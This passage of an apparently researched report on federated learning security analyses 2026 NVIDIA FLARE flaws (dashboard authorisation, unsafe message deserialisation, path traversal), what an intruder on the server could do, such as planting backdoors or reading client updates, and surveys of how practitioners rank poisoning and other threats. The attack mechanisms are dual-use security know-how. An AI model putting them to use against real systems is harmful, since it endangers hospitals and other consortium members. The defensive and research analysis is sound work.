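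MITRE's entry also lists code execution as a possible consequence but doesn't explain how an attacker would achieve it. Training jobs are one plausible route. According to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, researchers can bring their own code to a study and run it on participants' computers, subject to each participant's policy. NVIDIA acknowledges that this could be "a big concern to many organizations".

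### Unsafe decoding and path traversal

To send a model over a network, a program turns it into a string of bytes (*serialisation*), and the receiver rebuilds it (*deserialisation*). FLARE uses its own format, the Flare Object Serializer or FOBS. According to NVIDIA's *Message Serialization*, FOBS builds on MessagePack, which handles only simple items such as numbers, text and lists, so FOBS breaks anything more complicated into simple parts. The message also includes the object's type, which the receiver uses to select the code that rebuilds it.

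In CVE-2026-24186, the receiver did not check that name before loading the code it referred to. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2*, an authenticated participant could use this to run any Python code on the server that combines the updates. The fix makes the receiver check a list of permitted types before it loads anything.

The attacker needs a participant's credentials, but this requirement gives less protection in cross-silo federated learning than in some other systems, because the participants may be business rivals. Even if all of them are honest, a project with 20 hospitals has at least 20 client machines from which an intruder could steal credentials. The dashboard flaw could also have given an outsider credentials, so the two flaws together were probably worse than either alone.

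CVE-2026-24204 is a *path traversal* flaw. A program that serves files from one folder must reject requests for anything outside it, such as files in the folder above. One of FLARE's file-transfer components did not check for such requests. Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) warns that a remote user could read arbitrary files. These might include saved models and private keys on a server, or training data on a site's machine. NVIDIA does not specify which machines were vulnerable.

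The severity scores use CVSS, a standard scale with a maximum of 10. Each score is the sum of two figures, one for how easy the attack is and one for the damage, rounded up to the next tenth. The two component figures below are calculated from the published ratings.

| Flaw | Access needed | Ease | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard authorisation | None | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Message decoding | A participant's credentials | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
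| Path traversal | Low-level access | 2.84 | 3.60 | 6.5 |

The first two flaws have the same damage score, so their ratings differ only because of the need for credentials. All three ratings are based on the assumption that damage stays within the flawed system, which is doubtful in a federation because the server sends models and jobs to other organisations' computers. The path traversal flaw may also deserve a rating above "medium", since someone who steals a private key can impersonate its owner.

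### Four years of decoding flaws

FLARE originally exchanged data in *pickle*, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle rebuilds an object by following instructions in the data, and those instructions can include running a program. An attacker who sends a malicious pickle file can therefore run a program on the computer that opens it.

| Fixed in | Problem |
|---|---|
| 2.1.2 | FLARE sent the certificate authority's credentials in pickle |
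| 2.1.2 | FLARE loaded configuration files in the YAML format with an unsafe function |
| 2.1.4 | FLARE decoded untrusted data with pickle |
| 2.7.0 | FOBS registered types automatically, and FLARE used an unsafe loader for PyTorch models |
| 2.7.2 | FOBS did not check the type named in a message |

The first two problems became public in July 2022, in advisories recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) and *CVE-2022-31605* (2022). The third followed in August. According to SecAlerts' *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), it had a severity score of 9.8, and version 2.1.4 fixed it by replacing pickle with MessagePack.

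NVIDIA describes FOBS as a replacement for pickle that "sacrifices convenience for security", but FOBS kept some of that convenience by still rebuilding complex objects from a sender's description of them. The 2026 flaw was in the layer that FLARE had added on top of MessagePack, not in MessagePack itself. It was harder to reach than the August 2022 flaw, which an attacker could exploit without credentials.

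A model's parameters are arrays of numbers, so a receiver can read them without rebuilding arbitrary objects. FLARE 2.7.2 sends PyTorch models in *safetensors*, a format that can be read this way, but other messages still go through FOBS.

Developers can make the same mistake on other platforms. Flower, another federated learning framework, has a guide called *Communicate custom Messages* that uses pickle in an example but warns against using it in real applications, because pickle can run arbitrary code. A developer who copied the example and skipped the warning would recreate FLARE's 2022 problem.

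Centralised machine learning has similar flaws. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that Palo Alto Networks found three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, that treated a model's metadata as code. An attacker could hide a program in the metadata, but still had to get someone to load the model. A federated server decodes messages from every participant in every round, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to load anything.

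### What control of the server is worth

| Goal | Attack through the learning process | With control of the server |
|---|---|---|
| See one client's update | Subtract your own share from successive global models, which works only with very few clients | Read the update when it arrives, unless encryption hides it |
| Plant a backdoor | Scale up a malicious update so that it survives the average | Change the global model directly |
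| Get the training data | Reconstruct the data from an update | Reconstruct the data from an update, or try to run a program at the site |

Clipping, Krum and the median do not protect against an intruder on the server, because the server applies them and the intruder can switch them off or edit the result afterwards. Such an intruder can write the desired parameters directly into the model, whereas the attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper had to multiply an update by 100.

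Stealing patient data takes more work, because an intruder who reads a model update still has to recover the data from it with gradient inversion or a method like Suliman and Leith's. However, the intruder has the best possible material for such an attack and can use any technique available to a malicious server to get around secure aggregation.

The most direct route to the raw data is through the sites' own computers, which FLARE is designed to protect. Each site sets its own rules on who may run which jobs, and NVIDIA states that the central server cannot override them. A hospital that forbids custom code should therefore be able to refuse a malicious job even if an intruder controls the server. The decoding flaw may have weakened this protection. Clients also use FOBS to decode the server's messages, so an intruder could perhaps have attacked an unpatched client before it applied its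 rules. NVIDIA, however, describes the flaw only as a danger to the server.

Some other protections would still work. If a site adds noise to its updates or filters them before sending them, the server never receives the originals. Homomorphic encryption would also keep the originals hidden from the server, provided that only the sites hold the key, because it lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them.

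Trusted hardware, which FLARE 2.7.0 introduced as a technical preview, would give only limited protection against the decoding flaw. Attestation proves that the server is running the approved program, but that program could contain the flaw. An attacker who exploited it would run code inside the protected area, where the updates are readable.

### Evidence of exploitation

Nobody is known to have used any of the three flaws against a real project. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the dashboard and decoding flaws on 29 April 2026, the day after disclosure, and recorded no exploitation of either. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) reports the same CISA finding for the path traversal flaw. Cybersecurity Help's entries of 6 May list no public exploit for any of the three.

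These checks cover little more than the first week. CISA also judged that attackers could automate an attack on the dashboard, so one person could find and attack vulnerable dashboards in bulk. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) shows an exploit prediction score of 0.00248, or about a one in 400 chance of attacks within 30 days. This forecast covers attackers in general, so it is not much use to a consortium worried about one particular rival.

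### What ordinary security would have changed

| Measure | Dashboard | Message decoding | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing 2.7.2 | Removes the flaw | Removes the flaw | Removes the flaw |
| Safe message formats | No effect | Would have prevented it | No effect |
| Mutual authentication | Little effect, because new users have no certificate yet | Keeps out strangers but not participants | Probably keeps out strangers but not participants |
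| Least privilege | Protects other programs on the machine, but not the project | Limits access to the rest of the machine, but not to the updates | Leaves fewer files to steal |
| Network isolation | Keeps out strangers | Keeps out strangers but not participants | Keeps out strangers but not participants |

Only patching addresses all three flaws, but an administrator could easily have underestimated its urgency. In its release notes, NVIDIA calls 2.7.2 a "feature release" and puts the decoding and path traversal fixes near the end of a long list of bug fixes. The notes do not mention the dashboard flaw, the most serious of the three, so an administrator had to read the separate security bulletin to learn about it.

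Even after patching, an attacker would still have any administrator account they had created or startup kit they had downloaded. The operator of an exposed dashboard should therefore check every account and site, and replace the certificates if anything looks wrong. The dashboard creates startup kits, so it needs some way to sign new certificates. If an intruder may have obtained the root authority's private key, every participant needs a new kit.

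*Least privilege* means giving each program and person only the access they need. For FLARE, that would mean running the dashboard and the server on separate machines, and keeping private keys and training data out of reach of any program that serves files. Least privilege cannot keep the model updates from an intruder on the server, because the server needs them to build the shared model.

Mutual authentication was already FLARE's default, which probably explains why the decoding flaw required credentials. FLARE also allows unencrypted connections and one-way TLS, in which only the server has to present a certificate. An operator who chooses either has to identify participants another way, such as with signed messages.

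Isolating the dashboard would have been the most effective precaution before the patch existed. NVIDIA notes that users outside the operator's network may need port forwarding to reach it, so exposing it to the internet is often a deliberate choice. A consortium has to let its members reach the dashboard, but it can require a VPN or accept connections only from their network addresses. It can also switch the dashboard off once every member has a kit, since FLARE doesn't need it for training.

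Some operators leave internal tools open to the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Lava for a different NVIDIA program, which monitors graphics processors. Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, that showed the program's data without requiring a login. The scan did not cover FLARE, so the number of FLARE dashboards that strangers could have reached in April is unknown.

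## Which threats practitioners take most seriously

The flaws in NVIDIA FLARE were ordinary software flaws. People who build machine learning systems mention ordinary security more often than attacks on machine learning when they describe their security worries in their own words. When researchers show them a list of attacks on machine learning, they most often choose poisoning.

These surveys and interviews cover machine learning in general, and most participants probably train on data their own organisation holds. Some of their answers would change in a federated system, where other people hold the training data and receive a copy of the model.

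### Choosing from a list of attacks

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. At each one, they asked a developer who built models and the person responsible for security which of eleven attacks would affect the organisation most. The attacks included poisoning, backdoors, membership inference, model stealing (copying a model by querying it many times), model inversion (reconstructing training data from a finished model) and adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misjudges them).

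| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including flaws in software dependencies | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could give only one. The paper's count of organisations by sector also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. This does not affect poisoning's lead.

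The question was about harm, so a company could choose poisoning even if it thought an attack improbable. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have drawn attention because of Tay, a well-known Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when it explained its answer. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many were choosing among attacks they knew little about.

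Kumar and colleagues report 14 answers for poisoning or backdoors and seven for model inversion or membership inference, which expose training data. These figures don't support their claim that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy.

None of the interviewees chose the threat of a malicious provider recovering its customers' training data, which was the listed threat most like a dishonest federated server. But this is weak evidence about the danger to keyboard users, because the interviewees were businesses, and in a federated keyboard the business runs the server. A survey of keyboard companies would have the same limitation, since each company would be rating the threat from its own server.

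The lack of votes for software dependencies is also weak evidence, because the list mainly covered attacks on machine learning. Outside that list, the interviewees still put ordinary security first. One analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

### Answering in their own words

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Before naming any attack, they asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. They sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could count in several.

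| Category | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data, including leaks, sensitive records and sharing | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Organisational problems, such as explaining risks to managers | 20 |
| Privacy and privacy law | 16 |
| General machine learning problems | 10 |

The first category is too broad to rank as a threat, because a reply such as "data security" could refer to theft, poor data quality or even poisoning. It is more informative that respondents mentioned ordinary security more often than attacks on machine learning, since the question was specifically about AI. Poisoning was mentioned only seven times.

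Later in the questionnaire, the researchers described several attacks and asked how relevant each one was. One was an invented threat in which training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. So describing a threat can create some of the concern that a survey then measures, which may help explain why poisoning drew so much more concern in Kumar and colleagues' interviews.

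For federated learning, the respondents' reasons are more useful than their ratings. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Another five replies cited human checks on the data. Neither reason holds in a federated system, because every client controls its own training data and the operator cannot inspect it. Anyone who dismissed poisoning for these reasons should reconsider before moving to federated learning.

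In 21 replies, respondents gave the risk of a data breach as their reason for concern about membership inference. The 18 respondents from healthcare were no more worried about this attack than the others, although hospitals hold sensitive records and are typical members of federated projects. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

People who already knew about attacks on machine learning tended to worry about them more. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link between a background in cybersecurity and concern. The survey covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Three of its six statistical tests showed a correlation, but the two involving cybersecurity would no longer be statistically significant after the usual correction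 for multiple tests. Although the paper is dated 2026, it is weak evidence of what practitioners fear in that year.

### Who can reach the data and the model

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access, rather than what they feared, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks require. The last column of the table adds the access a client has in a typical federated system.

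| Attack | Systems that gave outsiders the necessary access | What a federated client has |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, with the model's parameters | 4.1% | The parameters of the global model |
| Backdoor | 4.7% | Control of its own training data, and usually the finished product |
| Adversarial examples, with queries only | 34.6% | A copy of the model to test as often as it likes |
| Model stealing | 35.3% | The model itself, so it need not steal it |
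| Membership inference | 37.3% | A copy of the model, often from several rounds |

Backdoors were among the least feasible attacks in ordinary systems, because 71.6 per cent of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Federated learning removes that barrier because the operator invites clients to contribute, so a client can supply harmful data or updates without breaking in.

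Thirteen of the 16 poisoning papers in the comparison assumed that the attacker could change 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent of clients a realistic maximum for someone poisoning data in a large cross-device system. Such an attacker gets access easily but has far less influence than most papers assume. In a project with ten hospitals, however, a single dishonest member could have as much influence as those papers assume.

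The percentages also depend on what respondents knew about their own systems. A company unaware of a flaw like the one in FLARE's dashboard would have reported that outsiders had no access. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) advises consortia to be more cautious, treating threats from inside and outside the group equally and designing the system as if no party could be trusted.

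### Why people who know the risks still do little

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies don't defend their models. Nearly half had not known about attacks on machine learning, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. The researchers recruited through a freelancing website and did not aim for a representative sample, so the reasons participants gave are more useful than the counts.

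One reason was that interviewees learned what their projects, courses and clients required, which rarely included defending models against attacks. The exception was an interviewee who worked on military intelligence and regularly saw such attacks, but still had to persuade suppliers that they were real.

The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about who should protect the model, naming security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the owner of the company. Many data scientists did not know how their colleagues had collected the data, so they could not judge whether someone had tampered with it. Federated learning could make responsibility even less clear. If 20 hospitals train a model together, each may assume that another member or the platform's supplier is checking for poisoning.

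Some interviewees objected to the cost. The one in military intelligence estimated that a company would need three or four expensive specialists. Others had no time. One who worked on economic forecasts argued that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors cost it money.

Misunderstandings also affected which threats interviewees took seriously. An attacker can often make adversarial examples by sending queries to a model and studying the answers. One interviewee, whose company let clients query its model over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to make them.

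Several interviewees said they would look for defences in the software they already used. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts assumed popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such attacks. The defences included in a federated learning platform may therefore determine which ones many operators use.

### What fourteen platforms include

Of the fourteen platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list a rule against poisoning. Six of the fourteen, including Flower, are only simulators, which leaves eight for real deployments.

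| Protection listed | All 14 | The 8 for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| At least one privacy technique | 14 | 8 |
| Differential privacy | 12 | 6 |
| Secure aggregation | 7 | 5 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 6 | 6 |
| Trusted execution environment | 1 | 1 |
| A rule against poisoning, such as Krum | 3 | 2 |

The gap between privacy techniques and rules against poisoning may exist because operators consider poisoning a minor threat. Chen and colleagues instead attribute it to defences that are complex, need a lot of computing power or require extra infrastructure. The evidence for these and other explanations is mixed.

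- **Cost.** This is convincing for Krum, which made the model much less accurate in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, but less so for Multi-Krum, which hardly affected accuracy.
- **Conflict with privacy.** Krum has to read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If this conflict explained the gap, platforms with secure aggregation should be less likely to list a rule against poisoning. In fact, two of the seven with secure aggregation list one, compared with one of the seven without it. The numbers are tiny, and a platform may not let operators use both protections together.
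- **Ignorance.** The developers of these platforms are specialists and have probably read about poisoning. Their customers may not have, in which case few of them will ask for a defence.
- **Demand for privacy.** Organisations usually choose federated learning because they cannot or do not want to share data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that updates may not be anonymous gives them another reason to ask for privacy features. No comparable promise about poisoning brings customers to federated learning.

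Demand seems the most likely main cause, with cost contributing, but the table does not provide enough evidence to be sure. The table also understates protection against poisoning, because the clipping used in differential privacy usually provides some defence against it.

The table is an even weaker guide to what operators run. Its entry for Google is TensorFlow Federated, a simulator, and Chen and colleagues list only differential privacy for it. Google's live keyboard service also checks that phones are genuine, tests models before release and has used secure aggregation for some models. The table does not include FLARE.

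Researchers' priorities differ from those of the platforms. In their literature review *Federated Learning*, Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024) report that security concerns are more common than privacy concerns, and that poisoning and backdoors are among the most significant threats. However, a count of papers measures what researchers find interesting or publishable, and is no better a measure of danger than a platform's list of features.

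### Attacks that people have reported

In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents had seen someone or something get around one of their AI systems. Nine of them gave no usable description. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and five described attacks on machine learning. Three of those five involved evasion, in which altered or unusual inputs caused the model to make errors, but the two respondents who worked on self-driving vehicles doubted that it was deliberate.

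The other two were cases of poisoning. One description was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. This was not a federated system, but the saboteurs were in much the same position as a malicious client. They had legitimate access and needed no technical skill to do harm.

*Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reports a commercial survey in which 26 per cent of respondents worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning, about 18 times the share who described poisoning to Grosse and colleagues. Attacks may have become more common since 2022, but the two surveys also used different methods, and the sponsor of the later one, ISMS.online, sells a platform for data privacy and compliance. Poisoned data can also be hard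 to distinguish from data that are simply bad. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described a model whose decline looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

Public cases show that attackers do target machine learning systems in use. Mink and colleagues cite three:

- Attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it labelled harmless files as malware.
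- Criminals fooled the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonated its customers.
- Twitter users taught Tay to post abuse. According to Kakkad and colleagues, this took less than 24 hours.

Mink and colleagues do not describe any of the three as a federated system. However, outsiders could influence what VirusTotal and Tay learned, which is one important feature they share with federated learning.

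The evidence about federated systems comes mainly from experiments, and the early checks on the FLARE flaws found no exploitation.

Even a complete lack of confirmed attacks would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers succeed against 20 federated systems in a year, and operators notice one attack in ten and disclose one in five of those. Each attack then has a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the 20 does is about two in three. These rates are invented, but low detection is plausible because none of Mink and colleagues' interviewees monitored their models for attacks.

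Some attacks on federated systems are especially hard to notice. A good backdoor leaves normal accuracy unchanged, and a server or participant can reconstruct text on its own computer from what it has already received. Ordinary attacks, such as exploiting a flaw in a dashboard, may leave records in server logs, so incident reports would probably overstate their share.

### How the rankings differ

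| Evidence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from a list, Kumar and colleagues | Poisoning (10) | Model stealing (6) | Model inversion and backdoors (4 each) |
| Concerns in their own words, Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Data problems (52) | Ordinary security (35) | Attacks on machine learning (21) |
| Platform features, Chen and colleagues | Privacy (14 of 14) | Poisoning (3 of 14) | Ordinary security not compared |
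| Incidents described, Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Data breaches (6) | Attacks on machine learning (5) | Other ordinary attacks (4) |

The incident ranking covers machine learning in general and is based on 15 descriptions, so the order could easily change with a few more. No comparable count exists for federated systems.

Findings differ most on poisoning. Practitioners choose it most often when given a list of attacks, but few mention it unprompted, few platforms list a defence against it, and only two respondents described a case. Much of this difference comes from the questions, since Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most harm, while Grosse and colleagues asked about daily work. An organisation can reasonably fear poisoning most and still spend its time on passwords and access rights.

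Data exposure ranks high in every row except the first. Ordinary security threats rank high only where the study design allowed for them. Kumar and colleagues' list included few such threats, and Chen and colleagues' table included none.

The rankings also differ on the server. All eight deployment platforms list secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption, or both, which are meant to hide clients' updates from the server. Yet no organisation in Kumar and colleagues' interviews chose a malicious provider as its greatest threat. A company that uses a cloud service for its own models can rely on a contract with one supplier. Hospitals or banks that join a federation have to send updates to a server that a competitor may run, so they have more reason to insist on a technical safeguard.
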